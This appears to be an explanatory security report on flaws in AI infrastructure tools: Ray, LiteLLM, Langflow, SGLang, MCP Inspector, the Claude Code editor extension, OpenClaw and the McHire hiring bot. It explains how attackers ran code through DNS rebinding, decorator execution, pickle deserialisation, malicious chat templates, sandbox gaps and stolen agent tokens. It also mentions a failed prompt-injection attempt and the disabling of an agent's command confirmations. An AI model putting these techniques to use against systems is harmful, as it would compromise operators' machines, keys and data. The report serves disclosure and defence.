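A web browser is one of those programs, and it runs code from every site the developer visits. Ray therefore refused requests with a header that identified the sender as a browser. But in Firefox and Safari, a web page can change that header. Researchers combined this with *DNS rebinding*, a trick in which the attacker's web address starts pointing to the visitor's own machine, so that the browser treats the malicious page and the Ray dashboard as the same site. The attacker could then run commands on a developer's computer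 as soon as the developer opened a malicious page or saw a malicious advertisement.

Ray 2.52.0 fixed the flaw in November 2025 by properly checking where browser requests come from. CISA added it to the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue on 17 August 2026 and gave federal agencies three days to deal with it.

In both of Ray's CVEs, the dashboard let an outsider run a job. Anyscale calls the later one, which works through a browser, a vulnerability because Ray was supposed to block that route. It disputes the earlier one because it had never claimed that Ray checked who was sending jobs over the network.

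### McHire's test restaurant

Few people would defend the administrative login of McHire, a hiring website that 90 percent of McDonald's franchisees use. Applicants chat with a bot called Olivia, made by the company Paradox.ai, which collects their details and gives them a personality test. In June 2025 the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining it, an episode that they recount in ian.sh's *Would you like an IDOR with that?*

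They first tried prompt injection, which failed, apparently because Olivia could choose only from prepared replies. They then noticed that the login page for restaurant owners had a small link for Paradox.ai staff. They entered "123456" as both username and password, and the site logged them in.

The account administered a test restaurant whose only employees were Paradox.ai's developers, so by itself it gave away almost nothing. But it showed how the site worked for restaurant owners. The researchers applied for a job at the test restaurant, opened their own application and saw that the site fetched it by number. When they requested a slightly lower number, they received a real applicant's details.

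This second flaw is an *insecure direct object reference*. The server checked that the user had logged in, but not that the record belonged to that user's restaurant. The records contained names, addresses, phone numbers, the history of each application, and a token that let anyone log in as the applicant and read the chat. The researchers put the number of people affected at more than 64 million. That figure seems to come from the numbering of applications, because their own was numbered about 64.2 million. It measures what someone could have taken, though the researchers looked at only a few records.

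Paradox.ai disabled the password within two hours of the report and fixed the second flaw by the next evening. The test account had existed since 2019, according to Communications of the ACM. Paradox.ai called the lapse an isolated incident, but Krebs on Security (2025) reported that security breaches involving the company's employees in Vietnam cast doubt on that claim.

### The case for calling it a deployment mistake

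Nobody disputes that McHire's password was a flaw, because Paradox.ai both wrote and ran the software. Other companies install Ray and LiteLLM, so when a company leaves an interface open, the fault could lie with either the program or the installation.

Ray's maintainers point out that Ray cannot distinguish a legitimate experiment from the installation of malware. They therefore hold whoever provides the machines responsible for isolating the network, and developers responsible for running only code that they trust. On this view, a report that Ray executes jobs describes its intended function, not a flaw.

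Companies that host Ray for others can work with this division of labour. Google Cloud tells customers who run Ray on its container service to restrict network access to the cluster, explaining that Ray doesn't authenticate job submissions. Restricting access also protects against mistakes in login code, and LiteLLM has had several of these.

LiteLLM's security policy similarly excludes attacks that depend on a set-up mistake, such as an operator setting no master key. It calls these "explicitly not in scope". The company offers researchers $500 to $1,500 for a way into a gateway without a key, but nothing for a way to turn an ordinary account into an administrator's. This implies fairly clearly that it expects the key requirement, more than the limits on ordinary accounts, to stop attackers.

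LiteLLM does treat failures inside that boundary as flaws, though it pays nothing for them. *Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports two that the security company Check Point found. In one, a missing permission check let any account holder change the gateway's running configuration and then potentially run code on the server. The other let an attacker redirect the gateway's outgoing requests and collect the provider keys. LiteLLM accepted both, and versions 1.83.9 and later contain the fixes. LiteLLM's founders, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), stressed that the first requires a valid key, so an outsider could not exploit it on a gateway with working authentication.

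### The case against unsafe defaults

The opposing argument is that operators who follow a setup guide get whatever the guide and the software's defaults produce, and many never change it. Oligo makes this point about Ray, saying that the maintainers assumed users would secure their own clusters, but many did not, and attackers used the same weakness for two years.

LiteLLM's numbers support this only in part. Nine in ten of the gateways in Wiz's scan rejected the example key, so most operators who exposed a gateway had replaced it. The other tenth accepted the key, although their operators also had the guide's warning available. A warning that works 90 percent of the time is a poor safeguard for a program that holds every provider key a company owns, and LiteLLM is present in about a third of cloud environments, according to Wiz's data.

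Vulnerability databases do not consistently treat defaults that leave administrative interfaces open as flaws. Langflow's automatic login has a CVE number. LiteLLM treated every caller as an administrator when no key was set, which had much the same effect but has no CVE number of its own. After Ray added an optional login in version 2.52.0, another record, CVE-2025-34351, classed leaving it off by default as a flaw in itself. VulnCheck scores this flaw 9.3 and files it under insecure defaults (CWE-1188).

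The label matters because companies use it to plan their repairs. A problem with a CVE number appears in scanning tools, and a high severity score moves it up the queue. If an unsafe setting has no CVE number, companies depend on somebody finding it by reading the manual.

### One behaviour, scored 2.1 and 7.2

LiteLLM lets administrators write their own content filters, called custom code guardrails, in Python. The gateway might use one to remove customers' card numbers before sending a question to an outside provider. Administrators can test a filter before saving it for real use.

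When an administrator tested a filter, LiteLLM ran the code in a restricted environment and searched it for dangerous patterns. It did neither when an administrator saved a filter, and the code ran as soon as LiteLLM registered it. LiteLLM fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-59821, in version 1.82.0 in February 2026. It had the opposite problem with tool servers, where it protected saving but not testing.

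Wiz describes the result as remote code execution as root, the Linux account with full powers. In its test, the code ran as root inside the gateway's container, a sealed-off environment for one program. LiteLLM rates the same flaw 2.1 out of 10 in its advisory.

A severity score combines separate judgements about how hard an attack is and how much the victim loses. In OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3478* (2026) score for LiteLLM, the attacker needs high privileges, the attack works only under certain conditions at the target, and the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all low. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-59821* also lists high privileges as a requirement but rates all three losses as high, because the attacker can run any code inside the gateway. Red Hat's score is 7.2 on the previous version of the scale.

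LiteLLM's low figures make some sense if they count only what an administrator gains. An administrator can already start programs through a tool server and send the provider keys anywhere, so a second way to run code adds little. But "low" is hard to defend as a description of what the code can do, since the advisory itself mentions arbitrary code execution and the exposure of secrets.

The larger disagreement is about who counts as an administrator. The advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-59821* (2026), acknowledges that LiteLLM could treat any caller as an administrator on a gateway without a master key, so an attacker there needs no privileges. Changing only the privilege requirement to "none" in Red Hat's calculation raises the score from 7.2 to 9.8. Wiz found that on a version before 1.82.0, a stranger could become root in the container with one request if the gateway used the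 example key or had no key.

Each score is reasonable for some gateways, but a database can publish only one for all of them. LiteLLM's score of 2.1 applies to a gateway whose operator followed the instructions. A company that forgot to set the master key and fixes flaws in order of severity would put this one near the bottom of its list if it relied on that score.

The MCP bypass doesn't change the assessment, because it gives access only to tools, not to the page where administrators save filters. Expert Insights makes this clear, though readers could easily mistake Wiz's list of findings for one continuous attack.

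LiteLLM's developers were also less strict in practice than their policy suggests. Under that policy, giving administrator rights to everyone on a gateway without a key is not a vulnerability. They still removed this unsafe default in the release that fixed the filter, which they could do without changing their definition of a vulnerability.

### What Ray has changed

Ray's developers went further in November 2025, when they added token authentication. The token is a shared secret that every machine and user of a cluster must present. Saglam wrote at the time that it would ship as an "opt-out" to make the change easier, but it was off by default, and still was in August 2026.

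The new default for local clusters in Ray 2.59 protects a laptop from a malicious web page, which can neither read nor guess the token. It covers fewer of the clusters in Oligo's reports because, according to Ray's documentation, a main machine started by hand without a token still runs unprotected.

Version 2.61 closes this gap. According to Ray's documentation, the main machine won't start without a token. Developers who want an open cluster must explicitly configure it that way on every machine and for every program that connects. If the settings on two machines don't match, the connection fails instead of going through unprotected. Legitimate users must now copy the token to each machine before a cluster works, which probably explains why Ray introduced the change over several releases.

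The token controls only who may use the cluster, and anyone who has it can do anything there. The token never expires, Ray stores it in plain text, and it crosses the network unencrypted unless the operator adds encryption. An employee who put it in a public repository would expose the whole cluster, much as LiteLLM's employee exposed the Agent Platform.

Ray's maintainers describe the token as an additional layer and still tell operators to keep the cluster on a closed network. Saglam goes further and warns that every machine inside that network is in effect authorised to submit work, so operators should keep the network as small as they can. The new default does not protect clusters on older versions until somebody upgrades them, and owners are least likely to upgrade clusters they have forgotten.

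## Why does AI software run code that strangers send it?

Ray and the support assistant's agent builder and notebook server run submitted code because that is their purpose. Other parts of the system do it less obviously. An inference server may run instructions hidden in a message it unpacks or a model file it loads, and a gateway may run a content filter that an intruder wrote.

The notebook server is the simplest case. If an operator turns off Jupyter's token authentication, anyone who can reach the server can run code with the data scientist's permissions. There is no faulty code to repair, because the server is designed to run the code its users submit.

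Langflow, the agent builder, looks less like a programming tool because employees mostly connect boxes on a screen. But each box, called a component, contains Python code that users can edit. Sunkavally (2025), in *Unsafe at Any Speed*, calls this "remote code execution as a feature" and considers several older CVE records for Langflow questionable. The attacks in those records seemed to require that the attacker already had a login or that the operator had turned logins off.

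Sunkavally, who works at Horizon3.ai, wanted to know whether a stranger could run code on a Langflow server that did require a login. Researchers have since found several ways to do it, along with others that work only because of Langflow's default settings:

| Flaw | How a stranger's code could run | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-3248 | A code checker that needed no login | 1.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-0768 | The same checker, again without a login | No version named |
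| CVE-2026-33017 | A public workflow that the caller could replace | 1.9.0 |
| CVE-2026-10561 | A Python component with an ineffective restriction, plus automatic login | 1.9.4 |
| CVE-2026-9198 | The code checker plus automatic login | 1.10.1 |
| CVE-2026-13448 | A public workflow with components that a filter missed | 1.10.2 |
| CVE-2026-93680 and CVE-2026-110186 | Automatic login plus Langflow's MCP tools | 1.13.0 |

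### Checking code by running part of it

Langflow has an endpoint that checks whether a piece of Python is valid, presumably so that users learn about mistakes while they edit a component. Before version 1.3.0, released in March 2025, anyone could call it without logging in. This might have been harmless, because a program can check code without running it. Langflow's check worked as follows:

1. It parsed the text, which means working out its structure without running anything, and picked out the imports and the function definitions. An import loads another Python module.
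2. It loaded each module named in an import, to see whether that worked.
3. It compiled each function definition and executed it.

Executing a function's definition does not execute the function, so the third step is less reckless than it sounds. If a developer defines a function that deletes old invoices, Python stores the instructions under the function's name and deletes no invoices until another line of code calls the function.

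However, Python runs some parts of a function definition straight away. When it reads the definition, it works out any default values for the function's inputs, such as today's date. It also evaluates any *decorator*, a line above the definition that wraps the function in extra behaviour, such as a login check, to find out what the wrapper is. Both can contain almost any expression, including one that starts a program, so Langflow could run an attacker's command while checking whether the code was valid.

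Sunkavally first tried the imports, but there seemed to be no way for an attacker to put the necessary file on the server beforehand. Sunkavally then tried the decorators, which worked. Langflow also returned error messages to the caller, so an attacker could make the code fail on purpose and read a command's output in the error. On a server with a login, this could reveal the superuser's name and password.

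Langflow's developers fixed the flaw by requiring a login for the endpoint. They left the check itself unchanged, so it still ran the code it was checking. That was consistent with the rest of the product, in which every logged-in user can run code. Sunkavally points out that an ordinary user could still become a superuser through the check, but could also do so without it, and wonders why Langflow distinguishes between the two kinds of user. After the fix, however, the login was the only thing stopping a stranger from running code on the server.

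### A public workflow that the visitor could replace

Some Langflow endpoints can't require a login because an operator may publish a workflow for people without accounts, as the company in the example might do with its returns assistant. The server then has to build that workflow for anonymous visitors.

The GCVE (2026) record for CVE-2026-33017 describes the mistake in this feature. When a visitor requests a public workflow, Langflow normally fetches it from its database. But the visitor could also include their own workflow in the request, and Langflow would build that one instead. Workflow components contain Python, so the visitor could put any code in them. Langflow ran that code without a *sandbox*, a restricted environment that limits what a program can do.

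Requiring a login would have defeated the purpose of a public workflow. The software should instead have checked the content of each request, because a visitor with permission to use a workflow had no reason to supply a new one. The record gives 1.9.0 as the first fixed version, but the US National Vulnerability Database lists only versions before 1.8.2 as vulnerable. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 25 March 2026, five days after the record appeared.

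Langflow also began to check public workflows for components that can run code. But its list of forbidden components left out at least three kinds of agent component that execute code, according to IBM's *Langflow is affected by remote code execution, denial of service, path traversal* (2026), so a stranger could still run code on the server through a public workflow. IBM, which handles vulnerability reports for Langflow, rates this later flaw 8.1, below most of the others, because it considers the attack harder to carry out.

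### An automatic login meant for development

A login requirement doesn't protect a server that logs everyone in automatically. Langflow has a setting that does this, making every visitor a superuser. The setting is convenient on a developer's own laptop, where nobody else should be able to connect, but a comment in Langflow's code warns that it "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments". The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports that the setting was still on by default in version 1.12.8, released in October 2026.

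Langflow's auto-login endpoint issued superuser tokens that lasted 365 days, according to IBM's *Unauthenticated Superuser Token Issuance via Auto-Login Endpoint* (2026). Langflow's default settings also let other websites request tokens through a visitor's browser and read the replies. A malicious web page could therefore steal a token from a developer who opened it, even if Langflow ran on a private network, as in the browser attack on Ray.

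The 2025 repair made the code checker require a login, but a default installation gave one to anybody who asked, which largely undid the repair. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Auto-Login Bypass and Code Validation* (2026) describes CVE-2026-9198, in which an attacker gets a superuser token through auto-login and then uses it to submit code for checking. The checker still ran decorators and default values more than a year after Sunkavally had publicly explained the problem.

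The same combination may account for CVE-2026-0768. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found they could run code through the checker without logging in. The company's Zero Day Initiative, which passes such findings to software makers, reported this to Langflow in July 2025, more than three months after Langflow began requiring a login for the checker. The initiative asked about progress in September and October, and in January 2026 it published *(0Day) Langflow code Code Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) without a fix to recommend. The advisory does not explain how the attack got past the login, but automatic login would explain it if the researchers tested a default installation. If so, the fix IBM announced in July 2026 came almost a year after their report. Arghire's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reports that attackers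 were using CVE-2026-0768 by 1 September.

Sunkavally wrote in 2025 that most Langflow servers on the internet had authentication turned on. The original checker flaw affected those servers anyway, but the attacks that rely on automatic login affect only servers whose operators kept the default setting.

Some operators who changed the default remained exposed too. According to *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability*, an entry in Horizon3.ai's documentation, Langflow versions up to 1.10.1 created a superuser account with the same name and password on every installation. Langflow was meant to remove the account when an operator turned automatic login off, but it kept the account if it had a recorded login, and automatic login created that record during normal use. An operator who tried Langflow with the default settings and then turned automatic login off could easily have had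 a login page that accepted a publicly known password. IBM adds that Langflow enforced its built-in superuser credentials at start-up even when the operator had configured different ones.

Version 1.10.1 was supposed to fix the token endpoint, but automatic login stayed on. Trent (2026), in *MCP as the New Attack Surface*, explains that the earlier fixes shortened the tokens' lifetime, but the endpoint still issued them to anonymous callers. An attacker can submit code within seconds of receiving a token, so a short lifetime helps mainly against someone who steals a token and uses it later.

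In October 2026 IBM disclosed two flaws that still let strangers into Langflow. It described the first, CVE-2026-93680, as an incomplete remediation of the automatic login. The second, CVE-2026-110186, let an attacker run code through Langflow's MCP interface, which offers workflows as tools to other AI applications. In Trent's account, the attacker uses the first flaw to get a superuser session, lists the available tools, uses them to create a workflow containing Python code, and has Langflow run it.

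Trent gives more detail than IBM's bulletin, which says little except that the attack works through the listing of tools. The bulletin also doesn't say whether a server with automatic login turned off is vulnerable. The Metasploit security toolkit includes a public module for testing the first flaw, but the module doesn't answer that question, because its author tested it on a server with automatic login on and it only lists the tools.

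Langflow 1.13.0, released on 22 October 2026, fixed both flaws and turned automatic login off by default. According to The Hacker News, version 1.12.8 came out the same day and still had both flaws, so operators who chose the latest release in the older series stayed vulnerable. By 30 October, the KEV catalogue listed six Langflow flaws, including the original code checker, the replaceable public workflow and the checker's combination with automatic login. It did not list either of the October flaws.

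Changing the default can also lock out people who relied on it. Someone who has always been signed in to Langflow automatically may have no working password, and may be unable to sign in after upgrading unless they prepare the account first. According to Langflow's documentation, deleting or reinstalling the software to regain access can permanently remove the user's workflows. These risks may be one reason the developers tried smaller repairs first.

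### Data that contains instructions

Unlike Langflow, which is designed to receive code, other AI programs receive what their developers regard as data, in a format that can also contain commands.

Programs often send each other objects, such as a list of documents with a relevance score for each. The sender turns the object into a series of bytes, which is called *serialisation*, and the receiver rebuilds the object from those bytes. JSON, a common format, can describe only simple values such as text, numbers and lists. Python's own format, pickle, can store many more kinds of object because it can include instructions for rebuilding them.

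A pickle can represent a calendar date, for example, as an instruction to call Python's date function with certain values, which the receiver follows to obtain the date. But the sender can also name a function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its input. The receiver calls that function while rebuilding the object, before there is a finished object to inspect. Rebuilding objects from untrusted bytes in such a format is called *unsafe deserialisation*.

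SecureLayer7's *CVE-2026-7304* (2026) describes a case in SGLang, an inference server. A language model chooses each piece of text by scoring every possible next piece. An optional SGLang feature lets users attach a Python function to their request to adjust these scores, for example to ban a word or force the answer into a fixed structure. The function arrives in the format of dill, an extension of pickle that can store more kinds of function, and SGLang rebuilds it on the server.

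Anyone who can send such a server an ordinary request for text can therefore attach a command to the request. SGLang runs the command while unpacking the request, even if the attachment is not a usable scoring function. In the support assistant, the attacker's code would have access to the model and to any files the company had made available to the inference server.

The feature is off by default, but SGLang's documentation recommends turning it on for DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4, two popular open models. SGLang also accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but the official deployment examples configure it to listen on all network interfaces. An operator who follows the instructions for one of these models can end up with neither protection. SecureLayer7 infers from the documentation that a meaningful number of vulnerable servers must be on the internet, but it has not counted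 any.

SGLang's developers chose this design so that callers could supply new scoring methods without changing or restarting SGLang, and nobody had to build a system for installing plug-ins. But the option applies to the whole server, so an operator can't allow custom functions from the company's engineers and refuse them from everyone else.

SecureLayer7 lists four missing safeguards that it says would have stopped the flaw, but its own article gives reasons to doubt three of them. One is a list of permitted functions, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around such lists in pickle. Another is a size limit, but a working malicious object can be only about 80 bytes long. A third is a check that the rebuilt object is of the right type, but the command has already run by then. The fourth, a digital signature, would be effective, but SecureLayer7 wants the signing key to stay on the server,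 so callers could send only functions that the server had already approved.

If the server has to approve the functions anyway, callers don't need to send them. SecureLayer7's main recommendation is that the operator install a set of scoring functions and that callers choose one by name. A name is plain text, so SGLang would have nothing to rebuild. Users could no longer write a function for a single request, but most probably need only a few standard ones. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, published the problem on 18 May 2026, and the vulnerable code was still in SGLang in June.

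Inference servers have also used pickle for messages between their own processes. In 2025 Oligo Security, the company that reported the attacks on Ray, found that developers had copied the same unsafe code between several of these servers. The code received messages through ZeroMQ, a messaging library, and rebuilt their contents with pickle. Oligo named the pattern ShadowMQ. Fixing the code in one project did not automatically fix the copies in the others.

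An attacker normally needs access to an internal port to exploit a flaw like ShadowMQ, and a company has no reason to open that port to customers. CVE-2026-7304 is more dangerous in this respect because the command travels in a function attached to a normal request to the model. Operators can't block the port that receives these requests without shutting off the service. A gateway in front of the server helps only if it removes the attached function before passing the request on.

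### A program inside a model file

An attacker can also get code onto an inference server without connecting to it, by hiding the code in a model that the company downloads.

A chat model takes conversations in a particular layout, with markers that show where each speaker's words begin. The layout differs between models, so developers supply each one with a *chat template*, a short text that combines gaps for the messages with simple instructions, such as one that repeats a line for every message. In GGUF, a common format for model files, the template can be stored in the same file as the numbers that make up the model.

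SGLang fills in these templates with Jinja2, a Python library that many websites use to generate pages. In Jinja2's ordinary mode, a hostile template can use Python objects to reach functions that run commands. Jinja2 also has a sandboxed mode that restricts this. VPNCentral's *Malicious GGUF models could give attackers RCE on SGLang inference servers*, citing CERT/CC's account of the flaw (CVE-2026-5760), reports that SGLang used the ordinary mode for templates from model files.

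Suppose the company wants a better way to find the right returns policy and downloads a model for *reranking*, which sorts documents by how well they match a question. If an attacker has tampered with the model's template, the model may still load without visible trouble. When a customer later asks about a kettle, the assistant sends the possible policies to be sorted, SGLang fills in the template, and the hidden code runs. An innocent question can trigger the code this way even if the server is on a network that no outsider can reach.

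The attacker has to get somebody to load the file, so this is a poor way to attack a company that uses only a few well-known models. The risk is higher where software downloads models from public collections automatically. The attack also depends on SGLang's reranking function, so a server that only answers chat messages would not trigger it.

CERT/CC recommended that SGLang switch to the sandboxed mode, but the maintainers had neither replied nor provided a fix when CERT/CC published. A similar mistake had already occurred in llama-cpp-python, another program for running models. Both programs treated the template as part of the model's description, although filling in the template executes the instructions it contains.

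### From an ordinary account to a filter on the gateway

LiteLLM is designed to run Python code that administrators write as custom guardrails, which filter content. In June 2026 Obsidian Security published a chain of flaws that let a user with an ordinary account install guardrails too. The flaws weaken an argument the developers could make for this design, that it is acceptable because only administrators can install guardrails.

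LiteLLM lets users create their own API keys and specify which endpoints each key may use. According to Daily Security Review, LiteLLM did not check whether the user was allowed to use those endpoints, so someone with an ordinary account could request a key valid for every endpoint, including the administrators' endpoints (CVE-2026-47101). With that key, the attacker could submit a filter containing their own code, which LiteLLM ran on the gateway (CVE-2026-40217).

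The chain has a severity score of 9.9. In some configurations, an attacker could also use the flaw in the Starlette web framework to start the chain without an account. LiteLLM's developers had given an earlier filter flaw, CVE-2026-59821, a low severity score, partly because an attacker needed administrator rights. Obsidian's chain is a good reason not to rely on that condition, since a mistake elsewhere in the same program let an attacker gain those rights.

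Descriptions of CVE-2026-40217 don't quite agree. Daily Security Review reports that LiteLLM passed the code of a submitted filter directly to Python without screening it. LiteLLM had supposedly fixed that problem in version 1.82.0, yet the attack chain worked until 1.83.14. DepScope lists an advisory that describes code escaping the sandbox for testing filters, which fits the later version better.

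Code on the gateway can also change a model's reply before it reaches the user, as in Obsidian's demonstration with the developer who typed "hello". The developer's software received the altered reply from the company's own gateway, so there was no obvious reason to distrust it.

### Why lists of forbidden code fail

Developers who must run other people's Python often try to make it safe by blocking the dangerous parts. They may search the code for forbidden words, limit the modules it can load, or hide the functions that open files and start programs. Langflow's developers tried several such restrictions, and each had a gap.

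Langflow has a component that runs Python code inside a workflow and is supposed to limit the modules the code can use, by default to the mathematics module alone. The component gives Python a list of the names the code may refer to. If that list does not include Python's built-in functions, Python adds all of them, including the one that loads other modules. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* (2026) explains that the code could therefore load any module, whatever the operator had permitted. IBM gives the flaw, CVE-2026-10561, the maximum score of 10 because automatic login made the component available to strangers.

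Explicitly giving Python an empty set of built-in functions would close that gap, but it would not make the component a reliable sandbox. Every value in Python, even a plain number, is connected to its type, and types are connected to other types and to their own functions. Code can often follow these connections from a harmless value to a dangerous function that the developers thought they had hidden, because removing a function's name from the list leaves the function itself in the program's memory.

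A search for forbidden words has a similar weakness. It examines the code before it runs, but the code can assemble a forbidden word from pieces while running. The same function may also be available under several names. A stricter search blocks more attacks but also rejects more legitimate filters, and it still depends on the developers having thought of every way around it.

The restrictions also have to cover every component and path that can run code. Langflow's operators can forbid custom components, which should stop users from adding their own code. IBM's *Langflow is affected by multiple remote code execution vulnerabilities* reports that one component lacked the check that Langflow applied to other components that run code. A user could reach that component through a second workflow, because the filter on that path blocked only a setting named exactly "code". IBM's *Langflow OSS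 is affected by arbitrary code execution* describes gaps in Langflow's scanner for components written by its AI assistant.

A dependable sandbox has to enforce its limits from outside the Python program. The operating system can run the code as a separate process, or in a separate virtual machine, that has no access to the company's files, keys or network. Code that reaches a function for opening files can still call it, but there is nothing valuable to open. The protection depends on what the company puts inside the sandbox. LiteLLM's container, for example, confines a filter's code, but it also holds the gateway and the provider keys.

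Even a well-isolated filter must read customers' messages to remove their card numbers. A malicious filter could still record those messages or spoil the answers, so the company would have to control who can install filters as well as where they run.

Many of the other features in these cases could work without running a stranger's code. Langflow's checker could stop after parsing, which finds syntax errors but would miss a module that isn't installed. Langflow's public workflows need only the version stored on the server. Inference servers can exchange JSON between their processes if they first convert complicated objects into simple values. Chat templates are harder to replace because models depend on them. Jinja2's sandbox is a reasonable compromise there, although it is also a restriction inside Python and could have gaps.

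## How do tools built into agents, editors and browsers become entry points?

The people who build the support assistant also run AI software on their own computers, such as a program for testing new tools or a coding assistant in their editor. These products often consist of two programs. Usually one of them, a helper, listens on a port on the same computer and carries out requests from the other, which may include opening a file or starting a program.

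A malicious page can make the user's browser send a request to the helper even if the helper listens only on 127.0.0.1, as in the browser attacks on Ray and Werkzeug's debugger. The request comes from the same computer, just as a legitimate one would. Developers have often concluded that such a helper needs no password because nobody elsewhere on the network can connect to it.

### What browsers block and what they let through

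Browsers enforce a *same-origin policy*, which mostly stops a page on one site from reading another site's replies. Without it, any site could load a visitor's webmail and copy the messages. The policy generally doesn't stop a page from sending requests to other sites, because ordinary pages load pictures from them and submit forms to them.

The browser may refuse to show the helper's reply to the malicious page, but this gives little protection if the request makes the helper start a program, because the program is already running by then. Sending a request through a visitor's browser in this way is called *cross-site request forgery*.

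The policy also has exceptions. A server can let pages from other sites read its replies, and some developers allow every site to make testing easier. The policy doesn't cover WebSocket connections, which stay open so that both sides can send messages at any time. DNS rebinding, used in the Ray attack, also bypasses the policy.

A helper can check the Origin header, where the browser records the site that a request came from. It can also require a secret that a web page cannot obtain. The secret is the more dependable defence because browsers omit the header from some requests.

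### MCP Inspector

Suppose an engineer writes an MCP server that lets the support assistant look up a customer's orders, and wants to test it by hand before connecting it to the model. Anthropic, the AI company that created MCP, offers MCP Inspector for this purpose. The security company Tenable put the Inspector's downloads at more than 38,000 a week. Lumelsky (2025), in *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, reports that the development command in MCP's official quickstart starts the Inspector by default, so some developers may have run it without choosing to.

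The Inspector has two halves, a web page and a *proxy*, a program that passes messages between the page and the MCP server. The page needs the proxy because many MCP servers are local programs, and a web page can't start those. A test works as follows:

1. The engineer enters the command that starts the MCP server.
2. The page sends this command to the proxy in a web request.
3. The proxy starts the program and relays messages in both directions.

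In versions before 0.14.1, the proxy did not check who had sent a request (CVE-2025-49596). Tenable's researchers noticed this flaw when they connected the page to a dummy server and watched the traffic. The request contained a command but no credential, so they tried a harmless command that waits for ten seconds, and the proxy ran it.

In these versions the proxy listened on all network interfaces, so someone on the same café Wi-Fi as the engineer could have sent it a command directly. If the engineer had started the Inspector on a public server, anyone on the internet could have done the same.

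A remote attacker could reach the proxy through the engineer's browser. In Tenable's version of this attack, a malicious page sends a request to the proxy at 127.0.0.1. The proxy's settings allowed requests from any site, so the browser did not block it.

Lumelsky, who works at Oligo Security, used the address 0.0.0.0 instead. Servers use this address to listen for connections, and it shouldn't work as a destination, but some browsers treat it as the user's own computer. Requests to it could get past browser controls meant to protect local programs. Oligo had reported this behaviour in 2024, and Chromium and Firefox still had it in June 2025. Tenable's attack suggests that this behaviour made the Inspector easier to reach but was not essential, because the proxy accepted requests from every site.

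In either case, the attacker's command ran with the engineer's permissions, which often give access to source code, saved passwords and the company's internal network. Tenable writes that visiting a malicious website was enough, "with no other prerequisites". But the Inspector had to be running, and many developers probably open a testing tool for only a few hours a week.

Anthropic released version 0.14.1 of the Inspector in June 2025 with three changes. The proxy now listens only on the developer's own machine, so other devices on the same network can't connect to it. It accepts browser requests only from the Inspector's own page. It also requires a random session token, which the Inspector creates at start-up and includes in the link to its page, much as Jupyter does. Developers can turn the token off with a setting whose name starts with "DANGEROUSLY".

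Tenable and Oligo both found the flaw. Oligo reported it on 18 April 2025, and Anthropic replied that another researcher had reported it on 26 March. That researcher was presumably Tenable's Rémy Marot, whom GitLab credits in its copy of the advisory. Tenable has complained that some coverage left its researchers out.

Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* counted 560 Inspectors on the public internet, mostly in the United States and China, but did not establish how many had the fix. The count is a poor measure of the larger risk because such a scan misses developers' laptops that only a browser attack could reach. Old copies are also easy to overlook because some projects install their own Inspector, so Lumelsky advises developers to check each project as well as the main installation.

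The new checks did not stop every attack through a browser. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* (2025) lists a later flaw that affected developers who connected the Inspector to an untrusted MCP server. The server could reply with a crafted web address that made the Inspector's own page run the attacker's code. Because the proxy accepts commands from that page, the attacker could again start programs. Version 0.16.6 fixed the flaw.

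MCPJam, another company's inspector, also lacked authentication and let an attacker run code (CVE-2026-23744). OSV (2026) published this critical flaw in January 2026, seven months after Anthropic's fix.

### An editor extension with an open socket

Developers run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a terminal, a window for typed commands. An extension connects it to their code editor so it can see which files are open and which lines contain errors. The extension did this by listening for WebSocket connections.

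The extension listened only on the local computer, as the Inspector's proxy should have done. But Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) explains that the extension did not authenticate the programs that connected to it, and browsers don't apply the same-origin policy to WebSockets. A malicious page could therefore connect and use the extension's functions. The extension picked a different port each time it started, but this slowed an attacker only slightly, because code on the page could try one port after another.

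The attacker's access depended on the editor, according to Anthropic's advisory, which OSV reproduces in *Claude Code Improper Authorization via websocket connections from arbitrary origins* (2025). In Visual Studio Code and editors derived from it, such as Cursor, an attacker could read any file the developer could read. In JetBrains editors, the attacker could see only the names of open files, the text the developer had selected and a list of syntax errors. Both extensions had the same flaw, but the JetBrains one had fewer functions to misuse.

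The two accounts differ on how easily an attacker could also run code. Datadog Security Labs describes possible remote command execution and says the victim only had to visit a website. Anthropic says that running code required the developer to have a Jupyter notebook open in Visual Studio Code and to accept a malicious prompt. In Datadog's demonstration, the researchers read a file, which requires neither condition, so Anthropic's narrower description fits the evidence better. Reading files is still serious because developers often keep cloud credentials in them. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8.

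Anthropic released the fix on 13 June 2025, the same date Datadog gives for the Inspector fix. The extension now writes a secret token to a file on the developer's computer, and Claude Code reads the file and presents the token when it connects. A web page can't read local files, so it can't get the token this way. The extension updates itself, but developers had to restart their editor for the new version to take effect.

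### OpenClaw's control panel

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became popular in early 2026. People install it on their own computer or a rented server and send it instructions through chat apps. It can read files, use online accounts and run commands. Its owner configures it through a web control panel that connects to the OpenClaw server by WebSocket.

Unlike the Inspector and the Claude Code extension, OpenClaw already required a token, but a flaw in its control panel (CVE-2026-25253, severity score 8.8) let attackers steal it. The panel could take its server's address from the link that opened it, and it then connected to that address and sent the token without asking the user. An attacker only had to put their own server's address in a link and persuade the owner to click it.

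If the owner's OpenClaw server was on the internet, the attacker could log in with the stolen token. If it listened only on the owner's computer, the attacker's page could use the owner's browser to connect, because OpenClaw did not check which site a WebSocket connection came from. The attacker then had the owner's control over the agent and could turn off the confirmations it asks for before running commands. Version 2026.1.29 fixed the flaw by making the panel ask before it connects to a new address.

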